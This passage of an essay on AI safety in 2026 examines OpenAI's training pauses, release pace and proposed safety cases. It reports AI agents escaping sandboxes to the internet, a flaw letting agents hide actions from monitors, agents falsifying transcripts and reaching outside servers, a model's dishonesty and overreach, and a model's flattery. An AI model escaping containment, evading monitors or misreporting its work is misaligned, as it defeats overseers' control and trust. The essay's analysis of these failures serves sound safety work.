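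The techniques with the fewest weaknesses would require developers to build AI quite differently and probably accept less capable systems, at least at first. One is "Scientist AI", which would explain and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai call their ratings exploratory, and some are inconsistent. For example, their table lists one technique as not vulnerable to deception, but their text says it may be. The ratings help show which safeguards rest on the same assumption, but they can't be used to calculate how likely safeguards are to fail together.

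OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that more capable agents could weaken both containment and monitoring, because they are better at finding flaws in each. During its September pause, the company had teams of agents attack its own containment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so monitoring was mostly still working when containment failed. But OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored.

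### Eleven weeks between flagships

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra about eleven weeks later, on 17 November. OpenAI also lists launches of GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between those dates. Anthropic and Google were releasing models at a similar pace. According to the dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), all three companies released new top models within ten days that month.

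OpenAI's urgent corrections have mostly taken less time than that:

| Problem | Response | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery (2025) | Restored the previous version | 5 days from the start of the release |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Paused some training and held back the largest planned run | Nearly 6 weeks from discovery to restart |
| Model reached the internet in September | Paused training of the most capable models and repaired containment | 11 days |
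| GPT-6.1 Astra's dishonesty and overreach | Withheld it | 7 weeks until the next Astra |

The second row began with the August pause, when OpenAI shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI wrote that it had kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. About three weeks later, a model in training got onto the internet through a gap the company had not closed.

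These figures measure how soon OpenAI resumed work, not how soon it fixed the faults. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that neither group had verified the fixes.

A lesson can also fail to reach the people who need it. In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, an OpenAI team had noticed an agent using a message board. The company's red-teaming in September found a similar delay in someone else's software. The developers of Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, had fixed the cause of a serious flaw in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem. They did not release a new version, so users of the released software were still exposed.

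Developers have less time to learn from a model than the gap between releases, because they have to train and test the next one before releasing it. If that takes six of the eleven weeks, they have five to find and understand a fault in the current model. Lessons that take longer can only help the model after next. Harms that develop slowly may take far longer to detect. If researchers took a year to find out whether a chatbot made its users more isolated, OpenAI could have replaced it about five times by then at this pace.

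OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* noted in 2025 that reasoning methods let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and that it was building automated tests to keep up. Automated tests scale well, but the GPT-4o update passed them even though some human testers thought it felt wrong.

Slower releases would not solve everything either. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases are very frequent and the changes between them are minor. He doubted that this described OpenAI, whose next system might be very different from the last. Frequent small releases keep successive systems similar but leave less time to learn from each. If a company spaces out its releases while it keeps training, it has more time to learn, but its next system will differ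 more from the last. To have both more time and similar systems, it would have to slow the growth in capabilities as well as the releases.

### Arguing for safety before training continues

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for 12 major launches, resigned in October 2026. He wrote that iterative deployment "guarantees periodic failures", according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi notes that Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction, so his objection to trial and error doesn't depend on Yudkowsky's argument.

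The safety cases that OpenAI proposed in September are a step in that direction. Safety cases usually support a decision to deploy a system in a given context, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe them. OpenAI's guidelines apply the idea earlier, to reinforcement learning, and don't cover deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several of the recommendations:

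- Check the training data and penalise models that exploit faults in their tasks.
- Track how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which training must stop.
- Hide a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automatic graders, so that training doesn't teach it to evade monitoring.
- Use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandbox.
- Store records of what agents do where the agents can't alter them.

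Several of the guidelines set rules for the next run based on failures from earlier in 2026, such as when the July agents falsified parts of their transcripts. They also require approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi welcomed the guidelines but wanted any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard blocked it or the model gave up. He doubted that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

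A safety case for training is unusually difficult to make because the system changes while the case is in force. The case can draw on tests of the latest version, but training is meant to produce a different one. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) explains that safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system they are responsible for and define the conditions in which it will work. He argues that doing this for advanced AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions. OpenAI's July test shows why the boundary is hard to draw, because the agents went to Hugging Face's servers, which an analyst might have left outside it.

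### Who slows down first

A company that pauses alone may fall behind rivals that don't. Anthropic had pledged to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes this change to competitive pressure. OpenAI's framework also allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under both provisions, developers would be least likely to take extra time when the race was closest.

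In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and international cooperation in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Anthropic has since delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, a decision it said was unrelated to any security incident. On 18 November, the day after launching GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI wrote that its new safety requirements were slowing its releases.

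That model was OpenAI's first public release to meet its "High" threshold for the ability to speed up AI research, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI*. If such models shorten the time until their successors arrive, developers will have less time to learn from each one unless they deliberately slow down.

Late in 2026, hours after Amodei proposed legislation on pace, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. As InfoCom describes the plan, companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each set level of capability. For the first level, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Brundage and the MIRI author had wanted. OpenAI left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments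 would play. It has published its own perplexity figures to help establish a common measure, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't check them.
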